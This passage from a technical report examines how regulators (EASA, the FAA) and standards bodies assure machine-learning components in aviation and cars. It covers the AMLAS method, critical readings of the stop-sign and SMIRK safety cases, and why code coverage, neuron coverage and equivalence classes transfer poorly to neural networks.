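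Developers can look for gaps by dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the samples in each. An empty box for fog at dusk would mean data is missing. These parameters can fail to describe images in enough detail, since nobody can list every possible background behind a runway. EASA concedes that judging completeness takes extensive expert work, case by case. It also advises applicants to set requirements for their statistical techniques before choosing them, to avoid "a posteriori justification". Otherwise an applicant could try several techniques and report the one that made its data look representative.

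EASA asks for more than ISO/PAS 8800 does on the choice of model. Applicants must set requirements for the type of model and the learning algorithm, and must weigh bias against variance. Bias is the error that remains in a model that is too simple, however much data it gets. Variance is the error that arises when a model is so complex that its results depend on the particular data it was trained on. Applicants estimate both for the type of model they propose, for instance by training it repeatedly on different parts of the data, and must show that they can reproduce the training. Their justification for the choice therefore rests partly on measurements that a reviewer can check. However, EASA sets no acceptable values and leaves applicants to define and document their own.

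**Generalisation.** Objective LM-04 requires applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap G is the difference between a model's error during development and its error in operation. A bound has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Suppose the runway detector is wrong on 2% of its training images, ε is one percentage point and δ is 0.001. The applicant could then claim, with more than 99.9% confidence, an error rate between 1% and 3% in operation. The claim depends on the data coming from the same conditions as the flights. A bound calculated from summer images would not hold for a snow-covered runway.

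To verify the model, developers measure its performance on the test set and test it against its requirements. They check whether training still produces a similar model after small changes, such as replaced data points or a different random start. Then they examine how the trained model responds to sensor noise across the whole operational design domain (ODD). They also test its robustness to snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs designed to cause errors.

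In the implementation stage, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, check that the conversion has not harmed the model's properties, and repeat the performance tests on that computer. Conventional software assurance applies to this stage. EASA notes that some hardware often used for machine learning, such as graphics processors, will need new guidance.

Finally, developers check that their verification was complete. They confirm, among other things, that the test data covers the ODD and that the performance evaluation covers every pair of ODD parameters, such as rain with low sun. EASA intends this step to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour, which is part of what structural coverage does for conventional code. The check is weaker than structural coverage because it could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, or one triggered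 by something nobody had listed as a parameter, such as unusual paint on the runway.

### Objectives without accepted methods

The concept paper distinguishes objectives, which are goal-based requirements, from "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods that EASA expects to accept as meeting those objectives. Applicants describe their proposed means in a plan for learning assurance. Neither the objectives nor the means are binding law, but EASA can apply them to a particular project through special conditions.

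The means vary greatly in substance. For independent test data, EASA gives a rule that an assessor can check by comparing files. For defining the ODD's parameters, it mainly refers to future industry standards. For LM-04, it cites statistical learning theory but concedes that its bounds for large neural networks are often too wide to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. Applicants can instead get bounds by testing on a large separate dataset. Formal methods, which EASA calls promising for robustness, so far work only for small regions of the input. EASA had hoped that the MLEAP research project would fill some of these gaps.

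EASA decided initially to refuse applications that would use machine learning in items at DAL A or B, because some means for these highest levels "are not yet available", rather than accept arguments in place of the missing methods. It limits unsupervised learning, where the training data has no labels, to DAL D, partly because generalisation bounds are even harder to obtain. EASA does not accept systems that continue to learn in service. Applicants also may not lower the assurance level of an item inside the machine-learning component, which would otherwise let them avoid the limit.

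### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA began turning this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data, and encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The notice sets out a generic framework, and according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second notice in 2026 was to apply it to the regulations for particular parts of aviation.

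Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology. If so, they resemble Part 2 of the planned ISO 8800 series, and applicants will need other documents for specific tests.

EASA's main step since then has been to release a third issue of the concept paper in June, for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also extends the guidance from systems that assist or work with people to "advanced automation", where a human may be remote or absent. EASA's September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) lists the first notice and the new issue among the agency's recent work, but no second notice.

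### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

The joint committee that wrote the statement of concerns has been drafting a standard to fill the gap. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. The draft follows the W-shaped process and adds a machine learning stage between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware.

Its first issue will cover only offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and freeze it before use. It cannot be used for anything above DAL C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, whose members include the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B. For air traffic systems, the draft allows software at the second-highest assurance level, which EASA's 2024 limit excludes. The draft does not cover cybersecurity or human factors.

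Progress on the standard, ED-324, has been slow. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In its annual report that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as "Draft", with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without them.

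The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its own rulemaking. It also shows how hard it is to agree on methods, since the committee has spent years on a text that covers only the easier cases and leaves out the most critical functions and most kinds of learning.

### The FAA's objection and its six characteristics

The FAA's more basic concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over how well the deployed model performs. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that would face extra costs if Europe and the United States required different evidence. The engineers report that the FAA has described, in meetings with industry, six characteristics of a trained model that applicants should address. The examples in the table apply these to the runway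 detector.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Distance between predicted and labelled runway corners |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Outputs for ordinary approaches, and for a snow-covered runway if snow is excluded |
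| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Average position error on new flights |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good the output is | The probability that the error stays below a stated distance |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Movement of the predicted corners when noise affects the camera |
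| Data completeness | Whether modelling data covers all valid inputs | Number of images in each range of light, weather and distance |

Applicants would write requirements for each characteristic and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The FAA's point reflects the difference between being able to meet requirements and actually meeting them. A firm could follow every step of a process and still install a detector that fails to detect the runway when the sun is low.

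The process still matters, because a test score means little if some of the test images were also in the training set. The divide is also narrower than the objection suggests. EASA also requires tests of the final model on its intended hardware, and the FAA's sixth characteristic describes the data used to build the model. SAE International and EUROCAE call the draft's approach performance-based. The FAA would rather judge the product directly where it can, and EASA accepts the same reasoning for AI tools that organisations use in their work. Under EASA's September paper, such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

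The six characteristics also leave much for applicants to decide, because the list gives properties to measure but no test procedures or acceptable values. The FAA settles these project by project in "issue papers", as it did for a Collins neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The FAA doubts in its roadmap that a single guideline defining one type of evidence would be feasible for every AI application. ISO gave a similar reason for leaving detailed requirements out of ISO/PAS 8800. But in aviation, the authority must agree to the method before approving the product.

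### Limiting criticality where methods are missing

Suppose an applicant wanted to use a neural network for a DAL A function and gave a well-reasoned justification based on success in other aircraft and excellent test scores. Under its 2024 policy, EASA would reject the application without having to judge the justification. An assessor applying Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 to a similar case would have to judge it. The requirements that Hawkins reproduces from ISO/PAS 8800 contain no comparable limit, so a car maker could use a learned model in an ASIL D function if reviewers accepted its assurance argument.

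The FAA's version is less rigid. It encourages companies to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects and move to more critical ones as they gain experience. It also considers how much risk society accepts from different kinds of flying. On a small drone, DAL D may be enough even for a system that could cause a loss of control, because the consequences are smaller than on an airliner.

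Applicants below these limits must still choose and defend their own metrics and thresholds. The limits reduce the harm if those choices are wrong. A "major" failure, the worst that DAL C allows for, can overload a crew or injure someone but should not by itself destroy an aircraft. A regulator can therefore accept weaker evidence without knowing exactly how much weaker it is.

This option suits aviation better than cars. Aviation has useful applications of machine learning that are not critical, such as altitude advice, which a pilot can ignore if it is poor. Camera-based emergency braking is inherently critical, and a carmaker can lower the demands on its learned model only by adding something else, such as an independent sensor, or by restricting where the function operates.

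The limits can also keep out uses of machine learning that would make flying safer. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect it to help helicopter crews find casualties and detect obstacles in poor visibility, but a rule based only on the consequences of failure takes no account of the accidents prevented. EASA may be reconsidering this. An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a proposal in the third concept paper to lower the required assurance by one level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except where a failure would be most catastrophic.

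The authorities present their limits as temporary, but it is unclear what evidence would justify lifting them. In 2024 the FAA thought that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years with focused research. It listed how to scale from advisory functions to safety-critical ones as a question still to be studied. Experience in service will not be enough evidence by itself. For airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours.

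## Three safety justifications examined

Developers rarely publish the full reasoning behind a safety-related learned model. A Swedish project, however, has published a complete safety case for a pedestrian-braking component, following a University of York method called AMLAS. Hawkins's stop-sign example has much the same structure and shows the kind of argument ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. In aviation, Collins Aerospace has agreed with the FAA on how to show that a neural network complies with existing rules.

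### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out AMLAS in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers build the safety case while they build the component, in six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Developers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must help to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness, and check the translation through expert review or simulation.
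3. **Data.** They specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They choose a type of model, train candidates and select one, recording their reasons in a log.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the selected model on data its developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the wider system and test the two together.

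Each stage ends with a section of the written argument, for which the York team provides a template. The fourth template includes a claim that the type of model is appropriate for meeting the safety requirements, much like the justification in Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800. Developers may base this claim on expert knowledge and past practice. For example, they might choose decision trees for a medical prognosis because clinicians can follow how a tree reaches its answer.

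AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, so a firm using it cannot rely solely on a justification that its methods can meet those requirements. The more critical the model, the more independent the verifiers should be, which may mean using a separate team or organisation. But AMLAS lets developers choose the tests and the pass marks. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on a single measure, since a system can then meet its acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. They also point out that some errors have worse consequences than others. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30.

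AMLAS assumes that someone has already derived the right safety requirements for the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable. It also deals mainly with supervised learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. A reinforcement learning model generates its own experience by acting, so developers write plans for training, testing and verification instead of collecting a fixed dataset for each.

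### A stop-sign detector for ISO/PAS 8800

BSI, the British national standards body, published the stop-sign example in January 2025. It is an illustration and does not describe a certified product. Hawkins, AMLAS's lead author, wrote it and reports no outside assessment of the argument, although a separate team prepares the test data.

The argument first turns the limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles into the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. These are different quantities. A detector that misses 5% of frames might briefly miss every sign, which would do little harm, or it might miss one sign in 20 completely and detect the rest in every frame. Both detectors meet the requirement, so the developers would need another requirement about consecutive frames to rule out the second.

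The next step turns the 95% into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. Developers can usually raise recall by accepting detections in which the model has less confidence, at the cost of more false alarms. Average precision combines the results at all these settings. It is the area under the curve that shows precision, p, at each level of recall, r:

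AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

For a single type of sign, mean average precision equals average precision, apart from any averaging over different standards for how well the boxes must fit. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs with perfect boxes and no false alarms, but cannot find the other 10% at any setting. Its score is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, so it passes. If the test images are typical of the frames the car will see, the detector finds the sign in 90% of frames and cannot reach 95%. A detector can therefore meet the second requirement without meeting the first.

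The opposite error is possible too. A detector with a precision of 0.90 up to a recall of 95%, and no detections beyond that, scores only 0.855, so it fails even though it finds enough signs.

Raising the pass mark to 0.95 would solve part of the problem. Precision cannot exceed 1, so a detector's average precision cannot exceed its highest recall, and a score of 0.95 would prove that some setting finds at least 95% of the signs. But the car uses only one setting, and the developers choose it partly to limit false alarms, so its recall may be lower. They would do better to measure recall at that setting, using frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres.

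Hawkins acknowledges that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold, but the example does not include that justification. For the requirement to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, he suggests showing that any box that fails the threshold would also break the 1.2-metre limit. But developers need to show the converse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out would fail the threshold. Suppose the software judges distance by a sign's apparent size, and draws a box 5% too narrow and 5% too short around a sign 80 metres away. The box still covers 90% of the correct area, so it passes, but the software places the sign about four metres too far away.

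The data consist of about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign on German roads. The car is meant for Britain, so the developers remove images of signs that British roads do not have. They accept images from a different camera because it has comparable performance and the same resolution.

One data requirement is for samples of "each viable combination" of the listed conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations before the developers remove any that cannot occur. Hawkins does not say how many remain. If the developers divided the original images evenly, each type of sign would have about 1,200, too few to show it once in each of the 1,728 combinations.

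The developers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They use mathematical models to create fog and generative AI to create rain and glare, and check a random sample of the AI-generated images. Adding synthetic images is a reasonable way to fill a known gap, but it does not show that the data contain every viable combination. AMLAS is more realistic on this point. In a similar example with 16,856 combinations, Hawkins and colleagues concede that most practical systems cannot have complete data, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they do not matter.

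Hawkins adds evidence against the choice of a YOLO model, noting that such detectors are known to generalise poorly to the open road. The developers respond with two training techniques, one of which blends pairs of images, and record how much performance improves. A reviewer can therefore see the weakness and what the developers did about it, but cannot tell whether another type of model would have done better, because the example includes no comparison.

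The final evidence is the robustness analysis, in which the developers add haze to images to simulate fog. The robustness requirement covers fog from "none" to "high", and Hawkins wants the verification to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. But he gives no results for human drivers. The model passes at haze settings up to 0.5, but he doesn't convert that setting into metres of visibility, so it could represent thin mist or the thickest fog the requirement covers.

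A list of approved test methods would not have exposed the flaw in the 0.90 threshold, because a detector that finds too few signs would still pass a correctly run test. A reader can find the flaw because Hawkins wrote down each step of the reasoning that connects the road to the score.

### SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking component

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) go much further in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and they say nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They published the code, 185 gigabytes of images and the full safety case. They believe their work is the first complete application of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors.

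SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. When it does, a YOLO model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the model finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data. The main part of the cage is a second neural network that compresses the image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, and SMIRK then leaves the braking to the driver.

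The team added the cage because it identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian (ghost braking), which the driver has no chance to counteract. To keep the safety case manageable, the team limited SMIRK to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

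For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues chose the smallest version of YOLOv5 that they judged to balance speed and accuracy well, based on its developer's published tests, and then confirmed that it worked in their simulator. They took the central requirement, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked this figure in a feasibility study and later in system tests. Such checks can show that SMIRK can reach 93%, but not that missing up to 7% is safe.

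The table gives the main results on the verification data, which contained 208,884 images. The limits are those in the written requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | YOLO model alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
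| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row shows that SMIRK failed one of its written requirements, although the verifiers concluded that it met them all. The requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of five-image sequences. The verifiers' results table sets this limit at 3%, and SMIRK passes only under the looser limit. Either the requirement or the table contains a mistake, and nobody corrected it before publication.

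The safety cage is needed to keep false detections within the limit, but it also rejects 2,762 images in which the YOLO model had correctly found a pedestrian. All of these pedestrians were within 50 metres. The verification images showed only three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The road worker accounts for 2,546 of the rejected detections, or 92%.

Borg and colleagues treated children as the most troublesome group and calculated that SMIRK missed them in 0.81% of images within 50 metres. Each pedestrian figure appeared in the same scenarios, and therefore in roughly the same number of images, so the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 8% for the road worker. That is above the 7% limit, which SMIRK meets only when the results for all three figures are combined. But SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance".

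The team also looked beyond the overall average by dividing the images into "slices", such as women, children and running pedestrians. In the slice of pedestrians entering or leaving the camera's view, SMIRK missed 226 of 1,031 (22%) with the safety cage on. This slice makes up only 0.5% of the data, so it barely affects the average, and the team had set no separate limit for it. They described the result as expected and recorded it in a log of known errors.

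The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. They selected these from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions appeared together at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. Both counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking when a collision was imminent, which may be too late to prevent it.

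In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. A car braking hard on a dry road could stop from that speed in about 16 metres, so SMIRK should have slowed the car considerably before the impact. Borg and colleagues report no delay between the radar's warning and the braking, but this measure would not reveal a late warning. They do not explain why the car lost so little speed.

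The simulator also limits the evidence. The team tested for ghost braking with simple shapes such as cubes and cones, although its own examples of possible causes include animals. All the shapes had the same simple radar signature, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

Engineers from Infotiv led the verification and had no part in developing the model, which was mainly the work of another company, Semcon. Both companies were project partners and had staff among the paper's authors. The partners also formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and the journal's peer reviewers read the safety case. No regulator or certification body assessed it. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, and Borg and colleagues concede that this weakens their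 work.

Using separate verifiers and unseen data kept SMIRK's team from making the serious error of testing a model on its training images. The verifiers still used the wrong limit and overlooked the road worker. Outsiders can find both problems because the team published its requirements and detailed results.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level network

Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function advises pilots on the best altitude for a flight. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the function was deliberately chosen for a low-criticality trial, at DAL D.

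Collins had to justify to the FAA why its proposed evidence would show that the network meets existing airworthiness rules. It began with a white paper that described the network's design and operating conditions, the training data and how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training process. The paper also included test results showing that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

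The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not accept less assurance for the network just because it was part of a larger piece of software.

This is the only one of the three justifications that a public authority examined, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to judge. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report the network's error rate, the number of tests or the pass marks. An airline may reasonably trust the FAA's judgement, but it cannot check the results itself in the way that SMIRK's published data allow.

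Low criticality made agreement easier in two ways. First, a poor recommendation might waste fuel but would do little other harm, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. People tend to trust automated advice too much, so a pilot may not notice that a recommended altitude is slightly wrong, but the consequences would be minor. Second, DO-178C does not require structural coverage at DAL D, so the FAA could approve a method without first solving the hardest technical problem, which is finding a replacement for structural coverage.

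The task probably helped too. The network does the job of an existing algorithm, so engineers can run that algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many test cases as they like. No such algorithm exists for finding a stop sign in fog, so people must label the images or create them artificially.

The FAA is also sponsoring research on much more critical functions, such as the runway alignment system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a July report by researchers at GE. The Collins agreement is of limited help with such a system because a pilot close to the ground may have little time to reject a wrong answer, and the coverage objectives that Collins avoided apply in full at DAL A.

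## What coverage and equivalence classes can show about a learned model

The assumptions behind structural coverage and equivalence classes don't hold for a neural network. The structural coverage objectives that Collins avoided at DAL D depend on the assumption that programmers put a program's logic into branches and that each branch traces to a requirement. Equivalence classes depend on the assumption that a program handles every input in a class alike.

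### One input that runs all the code

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what happens to coverage. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use one with two inputs, x and y, and six hidden neurons in two layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. It outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The first layer is:

a₁ = max(0, 4x + y)
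a₂ = max(0, −2y)
a₃ = max(0, y − x)

The second layer takes these three results as its inputs:

b₁ = max(0, 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃)
b₂ = max(0, 3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃)
b₃ = max(0, −a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃)

Suppose that x and y summarise a camera image, a last step computes a score s = b₁ + b₂ − b₃, and ordinary code elsewhere reports a pedestrian if s is positive. For the input (0, 1), the first-layer sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the neurons output 1, 0 and 1. The second-layer sums are 3, −2 and 8, so those neurons output 3, 0 and 8. The score is −5, so the code does not report a pedestrian.

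A programmer would write all this as a short loop that multiplies, adds, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative. The single input (0, 1) runs every statement in that loop. The check for a negative sum comes out both true and false, so branch coverage is also complete. MC/DC is complete too, because the check has only one condition.

Larger networks give the same result. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested networks that recognise images, steer cars and detect malware. In most of them, one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage.

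The coverage figure means little because the code contains nothing about pedestrians. If training had produced a weight of −9 instead of 9 in b₃, the same input would give a score of 3, and the car would detect a pedestrian. The code would be identical, and coverage would still be 100%. A coverage report can reveal a forgotten maintenance mode because that mode has its own lines of code. It can't reveal an unwanted behaviour in a network this way, because no lines of code are specific to that behaviour.

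### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t in at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

With t = 0, the input (0, 1) activates a₁, a₃, b₁ and b₃, four of the six neurons. The input (0, −1) activates a₂, b₂ and b₃, so the two tests together reach 100% coverage. Sun and colleagues warn that a few training inputs can also reach 100% coverage in a real network.

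Neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than code coverage. In Pei and colleagues' networks, a single input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. To motivate the measure, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars but mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. Testers would miss this error because pictures of red noses are rare. If one neuron responds to noses and another to red things, an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without the testers having a picture of a red nose.

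The result also depends on the type of neuron. Sigmoid neurons always output a value above zero, so with a threshold of zero, any single input covers all of them.

*DeepGauge* (2018) introduced finer measures. The first three in the table use the lowest and highest output each neuron produced on the training data.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divide each neuron's range into k equal sections; the share of all sections that the tests reach |
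| Neuron boundary coverage | The share of all upper and lower limits that the tests go beyond |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | The share of upper limits that the tests go beyond |
| Top-k neuron coverage | The share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer in at least one test |
| Top-k neuron patterns | The number of different combinations of most active neurons, taken across all layers |

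These measures have odd properties as targets. A single test reaches at most one section per neuron, so with k = 1,000, one of the settings in *DeepGauge*, full multisection coverage takes at least 1,000 tests. *DeepGini* (2019) observes that, for the same reason, almost all single tests get the same score, so a tester cannot use the score to choose between two images. Full boundary coverage can be impossible. Neurons like those in the small network never output less than zero, so if some training image leaves such a neuron at zero, no test can go below its lower limit. Where that is true of every neuron, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

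### MC/DC for networks

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if both neurons change in a specified way. A neuron can switch between on (a sum of zero or more) and off, or its value can change substantially without a switch. Each neuron in the pair can change in either way, which gives four measures. The small network illustrates them.

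| Measure | Earlier neuron | Later neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches | Switches | From (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), a₁ and b₁ both switch off |
| Value-sign | Changes in value | Switches | From (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.1), a₁ falls from 1 to 0.5 and b₃ switches off |
| Sign-value | Switches | Changes in value | From (0, −1) to (0.1, −0.1), a₁ switches on and b₂ falls from 12 to 2.1 |
| Value-value | Changes in value | Changes in value | From (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.5), a₁ falls from 1 to 0.9 and b₃ from 8 to 2.7 |

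Apart from the switch that a measure calls for, every neuron in the earlier layer must stay on or stay off. Sun and colleagues regard sign-sign coverage as the closest to real MC/DC and as evidence that the earlier neuron independently affects the later one. Their example in the table does not support this. While a₁ switches off, a₂ rises from 0 to 2, which does not count as a switch because a sum of zero already counts as on. The formula for b₁ contains −7a₂, so this rise alone would take the sum from 0.8 to −13.2 and switch b₁ off. Switching off a₁ alone would leave the sum at exactly zero, so b₁ would stay on. The pair still counts as covered even though the change in b₁ came from a₂.

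A condition in a program is either true or false, so a tester who holds it fixed removes its influence. The analogy with neurons fails because a neuron that stays on can still vary in value, so keeping it on doesn't remove its influence.

With the value-based measures, the developer must also decide how large a change has to be to count. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required a twofold change in the later neuron for one measure and a fivefold change for another, and they admit that these choices were experimental. Under the fivefold rule, the value-value example in the table would not count. If a standard prescribed these measures, someone would still have to justify the thresholds.

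MC/DC is also hard to scale, because two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs of neurons between them. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which suggests that coverage criteria have a place in certification, makes MC/DC manageable in large networks by pairing groups of neurons instead of single ones. This reduces the work but makes the test coarser.

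The most demanding option is to test every possible pattern of neurons that are on and off. Six neurons have at most 64 patterns, but 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and Sun and colleagues consider the task intractable. Even covering every pattern would not be enough, because inputs with the same pattern can lead to different decisions. In the small network, the inputs (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.6) both switch on the same five of the six neurons, but their scores are 0.2 and −0.5, so the car detects a pedestrian for only one of them.

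All these measures rely on the idea that tests that exercise more of a network expose more of its errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and lists the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

### Classes that people define

Equivalence classes look easier to transfer, since a tester can define them without seeing inside the program, but a network may not treat the inputs in a class alike. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki describe a class as a set of inputs that is "intended to produce similar behaviour". In conventional software, a programmer implements that intention, for instance by comparing the speed with 30 km/h, but nobody does this for a network. A tester may group images of a "pedestrian in light rain" into one class, but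 the network receives only pixel values, and its weights determine where its answer changes.

Suppose that, for the small network, every input with x = 0.1 and y between 0 and 1 represents a pedestrian in light rain. When y is between about 0.17 and 0.85, the score works out as:

s = 3.7 − 7y

A test at y = 0.3 gives a score of 1.6, so the network passes. But the score turns negative at about y = 0.53, and the network misses the pedestrian in nearly half the class, so this one test does not represent the whole class. The value 0.53 does not appear in the requirements or among the weights.

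Testing boundary values would expose this error, because the network also fails at y = 1. But the class in this example is an interval with only two endpoints to test. Even a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 brightness values, and "light rain" does not set a limit for any of them. Testers can try images on the border between light and heavy rain, but the network's output may change elsewhere.

Pei and colleagues found such a case in a car-steering network based on an Nvidia design. The network correctly steered left when given a photograph of a road, but when given a slightly darker version, it steered right, which would have taken the car into the guardrail. Any sensible tester would have put the two images in the same equivalence class.

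The search that found this error compared three networks trained for the same task. A program altered an image until one network's output differed from the others'. The difference was a sign that at least one network was wrong, so nobody had to label the new images. The program could make only changes that resembled those on the road, such as a change in brightness or specks of dirt on the lens.

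Adversarial examples, a more extreme case, are inputs that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. A car may never meet one by chance, so finding one is little help in estimating how often the car will fail. But a single example does disprove the assumption of uniformity for its equivalence class.

Defining the classes is difficult. Salay and Czarnecki try to specify a pedestrian as something with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture, but this leaves out a person in a wheelchair. A rule that pedestrians are less than eight feet tall includes almost all of them, but also most litter bins. Specifying a pedestrian by body parts would also require someone to define "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels.

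### What the classes can still do

Classes are still useful for finding gaps in the data, as in EASA's guidance, because developers can count the images in each class without knowing anything about the network. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write data requirements in terms of these classes and to require more examples of the riskiest inputs. Classes can also reveal weaknesses that an average hides, as with the road worker whom SMIRK often missed. To find these weaknesses, testers need many inputs from each class, rather than one or two representatives, and must report a failure rate for each class.

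Developers can also turn the uniformity assumption into a requirement and test it. Salay and Czarnecki call a change to the input that should not affect the output an invariant. If F is the model, I an image and g a change such as adding snow, the requirement is:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

A tester can add snow to existing images of pedestrians and check that the model still finds the pedestrians. The images need no new labels because the right answer has not changed. A similar test that changes the brightness would catch the steering error. A related requirement covers changes that should alter the output in a known way. If a pedestrian moves to the right in the image, the detector's box should move by the same amount.

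These tests check only the changes someone thought of, on the images someone collected. The artificial snow also has to look like real snow. But a standard could name these tests today, and two firms could apply them in much the same way.

### Audits of ISO 26262, method by method

Two audits have examined how much of the software part of ISO 26262's first edition, from 2011, applies to machine learning. In 2017 Salay and colleagues assessed its 75 techniques, 34 of which are for individual software units. They sorted the 34 by whether they apply to machine learning as they stand, need adapting or do not apply.

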